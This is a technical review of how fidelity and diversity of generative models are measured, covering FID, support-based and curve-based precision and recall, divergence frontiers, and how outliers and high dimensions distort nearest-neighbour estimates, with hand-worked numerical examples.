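# Measuring fidelity and diversity of generative models separately: support-based precision and recall and their alternatives

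## What fidelity and diversity mean, and what a measure has to work with

A generative model is a program that learns from examples and produces new samples of the same kind, such as photographs of faces, rows of a medical table or the gene activity of a single cell. Fidelity is the degree to which generated samples resemble real ones, and diversity is how much of the variation in the real data they represent. Samples can look real and still leave out much of what the real data contain. Since 2018 researchers have proposed several pairs of scores, one for fidelity and one for diversity.

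Scoring a generator is harder than scoring a classifier. An engineer can count a classifier's mistakes on labelled examples, but a face generator has no single right output. Evaluation therefore means comparing a set of real samples with a set of generated ones, as Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) describe in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*.

### From samples to distances

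Comparing two sets of samples requires a distance between samples. Pixel-by-pixel distance works badly for images because shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large distance, even though a viewer wouldn't notice the change. Evaluators therefore pass every sample, real or generated, through an encoder, a network that turns it into a vector called its embedding, and measure straight-line distances between embeddings.

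For images, the encoder is usually a network already trained to classify photographs. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, used the image classifier VGG-16 because images with nearby embeddings tend to show similar things. Tables need a simpler encoding. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, gave each category its own zero-or-one column and rescaled the numerical columns to a common spread so that changing units would not alter the result. Either way, a difference that the encoder discards cannot affect the score, so the choice of encoder needs separate consideration.

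### Why one number is not enough

The most widely used score for image generators is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). It embeds the real and generated images with the classifier Inception-v3 and fits a Gaussian to each set of embeddings. If the Gaussians have means m and m′ and covariances C and C′, the score is ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½), and lower is better.

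In one dimension, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. Suppose the real data are spread evenly from −2 to 2. Generator A spreads its samples evenly from −1 to 1, so all of them are plausible, but they cover only half of the real data. Generator B spreads its samples evenly from −3 to 3, so they cover all of the real data, but a third of them fall where no real data occur. All three means are 0. The standard deviation of an even spread is half its width divided by √3, so A's is too small by 1/√3 and B's is too large by the same amount. Both generators score 1/3 because squaring removes the sign of the difference.

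The same problem occurs with trained networks. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018), which proposed splitting the score in two, compared pairs of generative adversarial networks (GANs), generators trained to produce samples that a second network misclassifies as real. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, two models had similar FIDs, 32 and 29, but one produced convincing images of only some of the ten digits, while the other produced poor images that appeared to cover all ten. On the celebrity faces of CelebA, the FIDs were 65 and 62, and again one model produced reasonable faces with too little variety (too many were dark), while the other produced more varied faces with more flaws.

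Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found a starker case among four versions of the face generator StyleGAN. Two of them had almost equal FIDs, although one made good faces with reduced variety and nearly every image from the other was broken. In single classes of the photo collection ImageNet, they found that the generator BigGAN had a good FID for "Lemon" and "Broccoli" while missing much of the variation, by their own measure of it. Their explanation is that when a class varies little to begin with, losing most of that variation raises FID only slightly. Both teams were arguing for their own measures, but the evidence in the StyleGAN and digit examples comes from FID and sample images printed in the papers, not from those measures.

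FID is still the standard. *CADMA* (2026), which proposes a newer measure of diversity, begins with the complaint that FID merges the two failures. Other recent papers criticize FID on different grounds. Lee and Pak (2026), in *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, collect cases in which a lower FID went with worse images. According to *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), real ImageNet validation images score 1.68 against the training images and many recent generators score about 1.5 or less, though people can still easily tell the generated images from real ones. The paper attributes this to reliance on one old encoder. Measuring fidelity and diversity separately would not fix the problem, because two measures computed on the same embeddings would still miss whatever the encoder misses.

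### Support, ideal precision and ideal recall

Most of the paired measures start from the support of a distribution, the region in which it puts probability. If there are finitely many possible outcomes, the support is simply the set of those with probability above zero. Write P for the distribution of the real data and Q for that of the generator. Then

- ideal precision is the probability that a sample from Q lies in the support of P, written Q(supp P);
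- ideal recall is the probability that a sample from P lies in the support of Q, written P(supp Q).

Precision measures fidelity and recall measures diversity. Generator A above has an ideal precision of 1 and an ideal recall of 1/2, while generator B has 2/3 and 1. The two values distinguish the generators' different failures, whereas FID is 1/3 for both.

The definitions ignore how often a generator visits each part of its support. A generator that devotes 99% of its output to a single kind of face and spreads the remaining 1% over all the others has an ideal recall of 1. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, want a diversity score to also reflect whether common real data are common among the generated samples and rare data are rare. The literature therefore uses "diversity" in two senses, covering the range of the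 real data and matching its proportions, and a measure can capture the first without capturing the second.

Sykes, Simon and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models*. A Gaussian gives every region some probability, so ideal precision and recall between two Gaussians both stay at 1 however far apart they are. In another example, the real data is white noise and the generator produces one photograph of a dog with slight random perturbations. Ideal precision is again 1, although the dog is not a typical sample of noise. The support is also ambiguous for continuous data. It is fixed only up to sets to which P gives probability zero, and Q may put a lot of probability on such a set. Sykes and colleagues conclude that ideal precision and recall are the wrong quantities to estimate.

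Cheema and Urner (2023), in *Precision Recall Cover*, offer a milder response to a similar worry. They suggest that we may not care whether the generator can reach a region with negligible probability under the real distribution, so a measure can require coverage only where there is enough probability to matter. In practice, an estimate from finite data already has a similar effect, though not by design, because it covers only the area near the observed samples and most of a thin tail contains none. Ideal precision and recall are better understood as descriptions of what we want to measure than as the values a program will return.

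### Estimating a support from samples

The distribution of real photographs, P, is unknown, so its support is unknown too. The support of Q is also unknown for many generators. A GAN, for example, can produce any number of samples but has no formula for how probable each one is. An evaluator therefore has only two finite lists of vectors to work with.

Each measure has to estimate a region from a finite list of vectors. It can't treat the real samples themselves as the support, because if the data are continuous, the chance that a generated embedding coincides exactly with a real one is zero, and every generator would get a precision of 0. It therefore has to guess how to fill in the space between the samples, and the guesses get worse as the number of dimensions grows. Sykes and colleagues prove a bound on the error for a related task, estimating how much two distributions overlap. For reasonably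 smooth distributions without heavy tails, the bound shrinks like N^(−1/(2+d)), where N is the number of samples and d the number of dimensions. Halving the bound takes 2^(2+d) times as many samples, which is 8 times as many in one dimension and 128 times as many in five. The VGG-16 embeddings in Naeem and colleagues' experiments have 4,096 dimensions, and their usual sample was 10,000 real and 10,000 generated embeddings. Real images presumably fill only a thin part of that space, so the problem is less severe than the formula suggests, but no practical sample is large enough to fill the gaps.

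A common tool for this is the k-th neighbour distance, the distance from a sample to its k-th nearest neighbour in its own set, not counting the sample itself. A nearest-neighbour ball is a ball centred on a sample with this distance as its radius. The ball is small where samples are dense and provide plenty of evidence about the shape of the support, and large where they are sparse and provide little.

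### Outliers, bad samples and modes

An outlier is a sample, real or generated, that lies far from the rest of its set. Real collections contain outliers such as corrupted files, mislabelled items and items that are merely unusual. Their k-th neighbour distances are long, so the balls with those radii are very large, since doubling a radius in d dimensions multiplies the volume by 2^d. A bad sample is a generated sample that lies outside the real distribution. Bad samples and outliers often coincide, but if a generator makes the same mistake a thousand times, the resulting bad samples lie close together and none of them is an outlier.

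Data often fall into clusters, called modes, such as the ten digits or the breeds of dog. Mode dropping means the generator omits or under-produces a cluster of the real data. Mode invention means it produces a cluster the real data lack. Sajjadi and colleagues imitated both with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their real set held five classes. In place of a generator's output, they used other photographs from the first class, then the first two, and so on up to all ten. FID was similar for the four-class set, which lacked a mode, and the six-class set, which had an extra one.

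Mode collapse broadly means that the generator concentrates on too few kinds of sample, but papers define it differently. Borji (2021), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, applies the term when a generator draws on only a few modes of the real data, which overlaps with mode dropping. In *CADMA* it means a local surplus of generated samples, whether or not anything is missing elsewhere. Räisä and colleagues test for it with one wide generated cluster stretched over two real ones, which is close to the opposite of concentration. The definition affects which scores to expect. *Scalable Single-Cell Gene Expression Generation with Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) predicts that collapse will produce high precision and low recall. That fits Borji's sense, but a wide cluster that also fills the gap between two real modes should lower precision.

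### Ten points on a line

A small example makes the measures easier to compare, because one can score it by hand. Take five real and five generated samples whose embeddings are single numbers:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real points | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Distance to nearest real neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Generated points | 0.4 | 1.6 | 6 | 8.5 | 12 |
| Distance to nearest generated neighbour | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |

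The distances are k-th neighbour distances with k = 1. Balls include their boundary, so the point 1 belongs to the ball of radius 1 around 0.

Four of the real points form a cluster between 0 and 3, and the fifth, at 10, is an outlier. Two of the five generated points, 0.4 and 1.6, lie within the cluster. The point at 6 is not near any real point. The points at 8.5 and 12 are near only the outlier, and whether that should count in their favour depends on what the outlier is. Judging by eye, a reasonable fidelity score would be about 2/5. Diversity is harder to judge this way because it depends on how close a generated point must be to a real one to represent it, and on whether a good generator should produce anything near 10.

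### Two demands on a score

The first requirement is that a few outliers should not change the score much. Naeem and colleagues list this among their conditions for a useful measure, along with detecting when the two distributions are identical, responding to dropped modes and having settings that are easy to choose. The Fréchet distance between the ten points does not meet this requirement. The means are 3.2 and 5.7 and the standard deviations about 3.54 and 4.30, which gives a distance of about 6.8. Deleting one questionable real sample, the point at 10, raises the distance to about 27.8, roughly four times as much, even though the generator has not changed.

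The second requirement is that the score should mean something on its own. A Fréchet distance of 6.8 doesn't, because the distance has no upper limit and multiplying all ten numbers by 10 multiplies it by 100. Such a score can still rank two generators on the same data, but Räisä and colleagues point out that ranking may not be enough. On a hard problem even the best available generator can be poor, and anyone deciding whether to use it needs to know that. They ask for clear lower and upper bounds that a measure reaches in practice as well as in theory. Salvy and colleagues also want the values in between to have a meaning, so that a score of 0.7 would correspond to a set with 70% good samples and 30% bad ones.

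It is hard to make a measure both easy to interpret and robust to outliers. A plain count, such as the share of generated samples that fall inside the estimated real support, is easy to interpret, but a single outlier can enlarge that support and cause many more generated samples to be counted as inside. The usual remedies are to replace the in-or-out count with a graded one, trim the data or cap the distances, but the result may then no longer be a proportion. Density, the fidelity measure that Naeem and colleagues proposed, uses a graded count to reduce the influence of outliers, and it can exceed 1. Robustness can also make a measure less sensitive to lost diversity. Distance alone cannot distinguish a corrupted file from a rare but genuine sample, so a measure that discounts isolated real points will also respond weakly when a generator never produces the rare ones.

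## Precision and recall as a curve between two distributions

Ideal precision and recall depend only on where the two distributions put probability, so they can't detect when a generator produces every kind of sample but in the wrong proportions. In 2018, Sajjadi and colleagues proposed a measure that does take proportions into account. It produces a curve of many precision and recall pairs for a single generator.

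### Splitting each distribution into a shared part and a remainder

The definition asks how much of P and of Q a third distribution μ can account for. Q has precision α at recall β if there is some μ for which

P = βμ + (1 − β)ν_P and Q = αμ + (1 − α)ν_Q,

where ν_P and ν_Q can be any distributions. ν_P is the part of the real data that the generator misses, and ν_Q is the part of its output that the real data do not justify.

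If P and Q have the same shape wherever they overlap, there is one best choice of μ, and a single pair (α, β) describes the comparison. If their shapes differ, it is unclear which score the difference should lower. A surplus of one kind of face, for example, could count as unwanted output, which lowers precision, or as a shortage of all the other faces, which lowers recall. Sajjadi and colleagues keep every achievable pair instead of choosing one. A μ close to Q favours precision, and a μ close to P favours recall.

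Nobody has to search through all possible μ, because the best pairs have a formula. For a finite set of outcomes ω and any λ > 0,

α(λ) = Σ min(λP(ω), Q(ω)) and β(λ) = Σ min(P(ω), Q(ω)/λ).

Precision is λ times recall, so each λ corresponds to a straight line through the origin, and the formula gives the farthest achievable point on that line. Moving λ from 0 to infinity traces the curve. At λ = 1, precision and recall both equal 1 minus the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between P and Q. The curve reaches the point (1, 1) only when P and Q are identical.

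The ends of the curve give the support-based precision and recall. When λ is very large, λP(ω) exceeds Q(ω) wherever P(ω) is above zero, so the sum for α becomes the total mass of Q on the support of P, which is Q(supp P), the ideal precision. By the same reasoning, β approaches P(supp Q), the ideal recall, as λ goes to 0.

For generators A and B in the previous section, whose output is evenly spread, the curve is a rectangle with its corner at the ideal precision and recall, so it adds no information beyond those two values. A curve adds information when the two distributions have different proportions within their shared support.

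### Two modes in the wrong proportions

Suppose the real data have two equally common modes, P = (0.5, 0.5), and the generator produces the first nine times as often as the second, Q = (0.9, 0.1). The supports agree, so ideal precision and recall are both 1. At λ = 1, however, the curve gives min(0.5, 0.9) + min(0.5, 0.1) = 0.6 for both scores. Other values of λ give:

| λ | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
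| 0.2 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.8 | 1.00 | 0.56 |

In the last row μ equals Q, so precision is 1 and all of the generator's output counts as good. The imbalance appears as missing real data, 4/9 of the total, all from the second mode. In the first row μ equals P, so recall is 1 and no real data is missing, but only a fifth of the output has the right proportions and the rest is surplus from the first mode. No point on the curve has both precision and recall equal to 1.

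### Estimating the curve by clustering

The formula needs a finite set of outcomes, but embeddings of photographs are continuous. Sajjadi and colleagues therefore pool the real and generated embeddings and sort them into 20 clusters with k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres and adjusts the centres. The share of real samples that fall in each cluster stands in for P, and the share of generated samples for Q. Because k-means starts from random centres, they repeat the procedure several times and average the curves.

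Two models' curves can cross, which a single score would not show. Two GANs trained on MNIST had the same FID of 49, but one made good images of only some digits and the other made poor images of all of them. The first had higher precision at recall levels below about 0.6, and the second had higher precision above that level.

To compare hundreds of models, Sajjadi and colleagues reduced each curve to two F-scores, which are weighted averages of precision (α) and recall (β). Each score is the highest value of F_b = (1 + b²)αβ / (b²α + β) along the curve. F₈ mostly weights recall, and F₁/₈ mostly weights precision. They scored seven types of GAN and a variational autoencoder (VAE), with 100 settings of each. A VAE is a generator that learns by compressing and reconstructing its examples. On the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, the VAEs generally had lower precision or higher recall than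 the GANs, which fits their reputation for blurry but varied output.

The result depends on the clusters. In the two-mode example, if both modes fall into one cluster, P and Q both become (1) and the curve reaches (1, 1). Djolonga, Lucic and colleagues (2019), in *Precision-Recall Curves Using Information Divergence Frontiers*, proved that grouping outcomes can never make the true curve look worse. With finite samples, however, very small clusters make the curve look worse than it should. If every sample had its own cluster, no cluster would contain both real and generated samples, and the curve would shrink to the origin even for a perfect generator. Fasil Cheema, in the master's thesis *Precision-Recall Cover* (2023), objects that the method has no formal rule for choosing the clusters.

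*Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (Simon, Webster and Rabin, 2019) reported two tests in which clustering gave the wrong curve. The first compared two sets of ImageNet photographs, each with 80 classes, and varied the share of classes in common. With 20 clusters, different classes landed in the same cluster, and the curves showed precision and recall that were far too high. More clusters might fix that. In the second test, the real set was about 60% female faces and 40% male, and the "generated" set was female faces only, so the curve should drop sharply at a recall of 0.6. No number of clusters they tried reproduced that drop.

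Kynkäänniemi and colleagues reported a different failure with StyleGAN. They applied truncation, which pulls a GAN's random inputs towards their average so that the images look better but vary less. The clustering method's precision was lowest for a heavily truncated version whose faces were good but similar, while a version whose images were almost all broken scored as nearly perfect. They suspect that truncation packs the generated images into clusters that contain no real images.

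Clustering may not be the only cause, since they used F₁/₈ as the precision score, and F₁/₈ also depends on recall. Consider a generator that reproduces exactly 1% of the real data, in the right proportions, and nothing else. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.01, but its F₁/₈ is only about 0.40, because even a small weight on recall matters when recall is so low. Researchers also disagree about what the precision should be. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues judge each image by itself, so they expect precision to stay high as the output shrinks to one realistic face. Sykes and colleagues, who repeated the truncation test with StyleGAN2, compare distributions. They expect precision to fall to 0, because a continuous distribution of real faces assigns zero probability to any single image.

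### Classifiers in place of clusters

Simon and colleagues extended the definition to any pair of distributions and showed how to estimate the curve without clusters. They express the curve through the errors of a classifier that labels each sample as real or generated. Let a be the share of real samples it labels as generated and b the share of generated samples it labels as real. Then α(λ) is the smallest value of λa + b that any classifier can achieve. If the distributions overlap heavily, every classifier makes many mistakes and precision is high.

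In the two-mode example with λ = 1, the best classifier labels the first mode generated and the second real. It mislabels half of the real samples and a tenth of the generated ones, so its error rates again sum to 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. In general, the best classifier labels a sample real when λ times its probability density under P is at least its density under Q.

Those densities are unknown, so Simon and colleagues train a classifier on half of the data and count its errors on the other half. The classifier's output is the median of ten linear classifiers on Inception embeddings. They try every threshold for calling a sample real and keep the lowest λa + b for each λ. An imperfect classifier has a higher weighted error than the best one, so apart from sampling noise, the estimated curve lies on or above the true one. On the face test with a true recall limit of 0.6, their estimate showed the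 sharp drop that clustering had smoothed out.

The method's classifier can separate the two sets by a barely visible artifact that no viewer would care about, a weakness Sajjadi and colleagues had already raised against classifier-based scores. Simon and colleagues accept the point. They argue that on raw pixels the true curve would shrink to the origin, because even good generators leave some trace, so an embedding is needed to hide such traces. When they compared BigGAN's images with ImageNet, the classifier separated them easily, while clustering made them look similar. They suggest that the classifier may have detected BigGAN's lack of variety within classes, but they did not establish the cause.

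### Divergence frontiers

Djolonga and colleagues placed the curve in a larger family. They measure how far μ lies from P with a Rényi divergence, which for finite outcomes is

D_a(μ‖P) = (1/(a − 1)) log Σ μ(ω)^a P(ω)^(1−a).

The order a controls how heavily the divergence penalizes places where μ has much more probability than P. As a goes to infinity, the divergence becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio μ(ω)/P(ω). In the original definition, βμ must fit inside P everywhere, so the largest possible recall for a given μ is exp(−D_∞(μ‖P)). Similarly, the largest precision is exp(−D_∞(μ‖Q)). A divergence frontier is the set of best trade-offs between the two divergences. At infinite order, converting each divergence D to exp(−D) turns the frontier into the precision-recall curve. Djolonga and colleagues proved this for finite sets of outcomes, and *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several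 Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (2020) extended the proof to general distributions.

At order 0, the Rényi divergence D_0(P‖Q) equals −log Q(supp P), the negative logarithm of the ideal precision, and does not depend on how P distributes its mass within its support. Support-based scores and the full curve therefore correspond to opposite ends of the same family of divergences.

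Order 1 gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For this case, *Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models* (Liu, Pillutla and colleagues, 2021) derives how the number of clusters should grow with the sample size. With n samples from each distribution and k clusters, the sampling error grows roughly like √(k/n), while the error from merging outcomes can shrink like 1/k. The two balance when k is proportional to n^(1/3). For 10,000 samples, n^(1/3) is about 22, close to the 20 clusters that Sajjadi and colleagues chose, but the result doesn't specify the constant of proportionality and assumes clusters tailored to P and Q, which k-means does not guarantee. Liu and colleagues also average over the frontier to get a single score between 0 and 1. This score stays the same when P and Q are swapped, so it again combines failures of fidelity and diversity.

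### Nearest-neighbour estimates and their errors

Sykes and colleagues (2025) keep the classifier approach, but instead of training a classifier, they classify each sample by comparing the numbers of real and generated points among its k nearest neighbours in the pooled data, with an adjustable weight between the two counts. They build the classifier on one half of the data and measure its errors on the other. If k grows more slowly than the sample size, for instance like its square root, the expected estimate converges to the true precision at each λ.

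That result does not show how fast the estimate converges. To get a rate, the paper uses a related estimator that smooths both samples into densities and computes their overlap. The error bound from the previous section applies to this estimator, with an extra factor of λ + 1. However, computing the overlap is impractical in high dimensions. For a version that is practical to compute, the paper bounds only the bias, not the variance. The bound is an upper limit, so actual errors may be smaller.

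Their experiments suggest that high dimension is still a serious problem. They fitted Gaussians to embeddings of real and StyleGAN faces, so the true curve was known, and measured the overlap between the areas under the true and estimated curves. For the nearest-neighbour method, the overlap fell from about 0.9 in two dimensions to about 0.3 in fifty.

When the correct answer is unknown, the choice of estimator can change whether the main problem appears to be fidelity or diversity. Sykes and colleagues used the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 to make 40,000 pictures from the prompt "butterfly", which served as the real data, and 40,000 from "blue butterfly". Improved precision and recall, which build supports from nearest-neighbour balls, gave end values of 0.65 for precision and 0.21 for recall, suggesting mainly lost diversity. An estimate based on Coverage gave 0.14 and 0.42, suggesting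 mainly lost fidelity. Sykes and colleagues found no estimator that was best in every test.

### Why practice moved to two numbers

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues objected that users must choose which points on a curve to report, and that the clustering method estimates the curve's ends poorly. They argued that the two ends are enough to separate fidelity from diversity and proposed estimating them directly. These two numbers also fit into a results table. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026), for example, reports improved precision scores of 0.79 to 0.82 and improved recall scores of 0.56 to 0.62 for four one-step ImageNet generators. *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?* (2026) also reports one pair per model.

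Some papers still use full curves. *Towards Uncertainty Quantification in Generative Model Learning* (2025) trains the same model from different starting points and compares the precision of the copies at equal recall. *Precision-Recall Divergence Optimization for Generative Modeling with GANs and Normalizing Flows* (2023) uses λ during training to favour one score over the other. Some recent "precision and recall curves" describe a series of generators rather than a single one, as the curve of Sajjadi and colleagues does. In *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026), each point is a pair of support-based scores for a different strength of guidance, a setting that steers the generator's output.

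The main loss in using only the ends of the curve is sensitivity to proportions, but the estimates there can also depend heavily on whether a few rare samples appear. Suppose the generator in the two-mode example produced the second mode only once in a thousand samples on average. Its ideal recall would still be 1, but a set of 1,000 generated samples would miss that mode about 37% of the time, and the estimated recall would then drop to 0.5. At λ = 1, missing the mode lowers the score only from 0.501 to 0.5.

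A pair of numbers need not come from the ends, though. Sykes and colleagues discuss several other ways to condense a curve, including the point where a line from the origin cuts the area under it in half. For P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.9, 0.1), the options give:

| Summary of the curve | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ends | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F₁/₈ and F₈ | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Each score where the other is 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
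| Point that halves the area | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Point at λ = 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The F-scores barely reflect the imbalance because they lie close to the ends of the curve. The area-halving point shows it clearly and still equals the ideal values when the curve is a rectangle, as it is for generators A and B. The point at λ = 1 also shows the imbalance, but its two scores are always equal, so it cannot distinguish a loss of fidelity from a loss of diversity.

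## Supports built from nearest-neighbour balls: improved precision and recall

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues estimate the two ends of the precision-recall curve directly. They put a nearest-neighbour ball around every real sample and treat the union of these balls as the real support, then build the generated support from the generated samples in the same way. Improved precision is the share of generated samples inside the real support, and improved recall is the share of real samples inside the generated support. A single outlier can inflate either score, and in high dimensions both scores are well below 1 even when the two sets of samples come from the same distribution.

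### Computing the two scores

The method takes N real samples and M generated ones:

1. Pass every sample through an encoder to get real embeddings X₁, …, X_N and generated embeddings Y₁, …, Y_M.
2. Find each embedding's k-th neighbour distance within its own set, written r(X_i) or r(Y_j).
3. Draw the ball B(X_i, r(X_i)) around each real embedding and B(Y_j, r(Y_j)) around each generated one.
4. Check whether each generated embedding lies in at least one real ball, and whether each real embedding lies in at least one generated ball.
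5. Average the yes-or-no answers.

As formulas, with 1[…] equal to 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise,

precision = (1/M) Σ_j 1[Y_j lies in B(X_i, r(X_i)) for some i]

recall = (1/N) Σ_i 1[X_i lies in B(Y_j, r(Y_j)) for some j].

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used 50,000 samples per set, the usual number for FID, and k = 3, which is still the most common value. Raising k enlarges the balls, which fills gaps in the estimated support but also extends it past the edges of the true support, so both scores rise. The team chose 3 because it kept the scores away from 0 and 1 in most of its trials. Naeem and colleagues object that the choice has no clear principle behind it, and *PrITTI* (2025), a paper on generating 3D city scenes, found the scores highly sensitive to k.

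Sajjadi and colleagues cluster both sets together, but here each support is built from one set alone, so packing generated images close together no longer lowers precision by itself. Like ideal precision and recall, the scores do not depend on proportions.

### The original tests

The main test in 2019 was the StyleGAN truncation experiment, where the clustering method had given the wrong order. The nearest-neighbour results matched what a viewer sees in the images. At full truncation, the generator makes almost the same face every time. Precision was high and recall was zero, because the generated embeddings nearly coincide and their balls shrink to almost nothing. As Kynkäänniemi and colleagues relaxed the truncation, precision fell and recall rose. For the StyleGAN version that produced almost only broken images, recall did not drop, but precision was much lower than for the others.

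One test used synthetic data for which the correct precision and recall were known. The real data formed five clusters in two dimensions, and a simulated generator covered between one and ten clusters, starting with the real ones. The scores were correct in every case. For example, the correct recall is 0.6 when the generator covers three of the five real clusters, and the correct precision is 0.5 when it covers all five plus five invented ones.

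Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also reported that recall rose slightly in a case where it should have fallen. They replaced a random subset of StyleGAN's inputs with the average input, which adds many copies of one typical face and leaves fewer samples for everything else. With fewer samples spread over the same region, the distances between neighbours grow, which makes the balls larger.

### Outliers in the ten-point example

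With k = 1, the ten points from the first section have these balls, which in one dimension are intervals:

| Real point | Its ball | Generated point | Its ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 to 1 | 0.4 | −0.8 to 1.6 |
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 to 2.8 |
| 2 | 1 to 3 | 6 | 3.5 to 8.5 |
| 3 | 2 to 4 | 8.5 | 6 to 11 |
| 10 | 3 to 17 | 12 | 8.5 to 15.5 |

The real balls together cover everything from −1 to 17. All five generated points fall in that range, so precision is 5/5. The generated balls contain every real point except 3, which falls in the gap between 2.8 and 3.5, so recall is 4/5.

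Most of the precision comes from the outlier at 10, whose ball has a radius of 7. Without that point, the real support would end at 4 and precision would be 2/5, the value that seemed reasonable by eye. Recall would barely change, from 4/5 to 3/4, because it is the fraction of real points inside the generated balls, and the outlier is only one of those real points.

Recall is vulnerable to outliers among the generated samples instead. Suppose a generator produces only 0.4 and 1.6. Their balls contain the real points 0, 1 and 2, so recall is 3/5. Suppose it also produces 20, which is far from all the real data. The nearest generated neighbour of 20 is 1.6, so its ball has radius 18.4 and runs from 1.6 to 38.4. That ball contains 2, 3 and 10, so one bad sample raises recall, the measure of diversity, to a perfect 5/5.

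Real outliers inflate precision and generated outliers inflate recall. The yes-or-no test makes the problem worse because every position inside an oversized ball gets the same score, as Park and Kim (2023) point out in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models*. The generated point at 6 therefore counts as much as the one at 0.4.

### How much outliers matter in practice

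Kynkäänniemi and colleagues argued that the large balls have little effect on precision, because they are few and far apart and a generator is unlikely to put many samples in them. But they did consider them a problem for scoring single images. Their "realism score" for a generated image divides each real image's ball radius by its distance from the generated image and takes the largest result. If every ball were included in the ten-point example, a generated point at 0.4 would score 1/0.4 = 2.5, but one at 8.5, which is near only the outlier, would score 7/1.5 ≈ 4.7. To avoid such results, the realism score uses only the smaller half of the balls, although improved precision keeps them all.

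Discarding just the largest ball would bring the precision of the ten points back to 2/5. However, rare but genuine kinds of data also have large balls, so a generator that produced them correctly would lose precision.

Later tests show that a single outlier can inflate precision or recall. Naeem and colleagues drew real and generated samples from 64-dimensional Gaussians and gradually moved the generated ones away, which should lower both scores. When they added one real outlier on the side the generated samples were moving towards, precision began to rise again once the shift passed 0.5 on every axis. When they added one generated outlier instead, recall rose again once the generated samples had moved more than 0.4 in the opposite direction, because the outlier's ball reached back to the other generated samples and covered the real data in between.

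Park and Kim ran a similar test with 10,000 samples per set and a real outlier at −2 on every axis. They found that precision was inflated at every k they tried. In a rough calculation for k = 3, the outlier's ball has a radius of about 15, the distance to its third-nearest real neighbour. When the generator is centred at −1 on every axis, its samples are typically about 11 from the outlier, so this one ball contains nearly all of them.

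In both tests the researchers moved the whole generator towards the outlier or away from it. The tests therefore show that a few large balls can matter, but they don't show how often real generators put many samples inside one.

Naeem and colleagues tested how outliers affect recall in a trained model, StyleGAN. They used the k-th neighbour distance to split its images into ordinary ones and outliers, in a ratio of ten to one. Adding the outliers to the ordinary images raised recall by more than 11% of its starting value on celebrity faces and more than 15% on bedrooms, although the outliers were more distorted. Some of the gain may still reflect real diversity, since Kynkäänniemi and colleagues noticed that StyleGAN's least realistic faces often include hats, microphones and varied backgrounds, which its best faces tend to lack.

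Balls can also be too large without any outliers. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (*The Fault in Our Metrics*, 2026) made a damaged copy of each of 5,000 photographs by adding noise to a compressed version of the image. Precision and recall between the originals and the copies stayed at 1.00 at every noise level tested, although the damage was clearly visible. This happened because a ball's radius is the distance to the third-nearest *different* photograph, and each damaged copy was closer to its original than that. The test is easy to pass because every copy has its own original in the real set, but the result shows that images with a precision of 1 can still have visible flaws.

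### Why identical distributions do not score 1

If the generator were perfect, real and generated samples would come from the same distribution, and ideal precision and recall would both be 1. The code that Naeem and colleagues published includes an example of this case, with 10,000 "real" and 10,000 "generated" samples drawn from the same standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions and k = 5. Improved precision is about 0.48 and improved recall is about 0.47.

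The balls are large enough on average. Take one real sample and rank the other N − 1 real samples and one new generated sample by their distance from it. If the distributions are identical, the generated sample is equally likely to have any of the N ranks. It falls inside the real sample's ball if it is among the k nearest, which happens with probability k/N. Since there are N balls, a generated sample lies in k of them on average, or five in this example. If the number of balls per sample followed a Poisson distribution with mean 5, only 0.7% of the generated samples would lie in none, but more than half do.

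The balls overlap heavily in some places and leave others empty. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026) explain why in *GICDM*, using the Gaussian case. In high dimensions, two independent Gaussian vectors x and y are almost at right angles, so by Pythagoras's theorem the squared distance between them is close to ‖x‖² + ‖y‖². A sample slightly closer to the centre than average is therefore closer to nearly all other samples. It becomes a hub, a point that is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. Samples slightly farther out, which Salvy and colleagues call antihubs, are not among the nearest neighbours of any other sample. A generated sample there falls outside every ball around a real sample and counts as unrealistic, even though it comes from the right distribution.

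In the 1,000-dimensional example, the squared distance from the centre has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 45. Approximating the distances with normal distributions gives roughly:

| Squared distance from the centre | Expected number of balls containing the sample | Chance of being in at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 955 | 6 | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 1,045 | 0.04 | 4% |

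The chance averages about 0.49 over all samples, close to the precision of 0.48 computed by the code. The table also implies that a generator can get higher precision than a perfect one. If all its samples were about 2% closer to the centre than the average real sample, its precision would be nearly 1. *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity* (Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed, 2023) analyses this bias and relates it to hubs.

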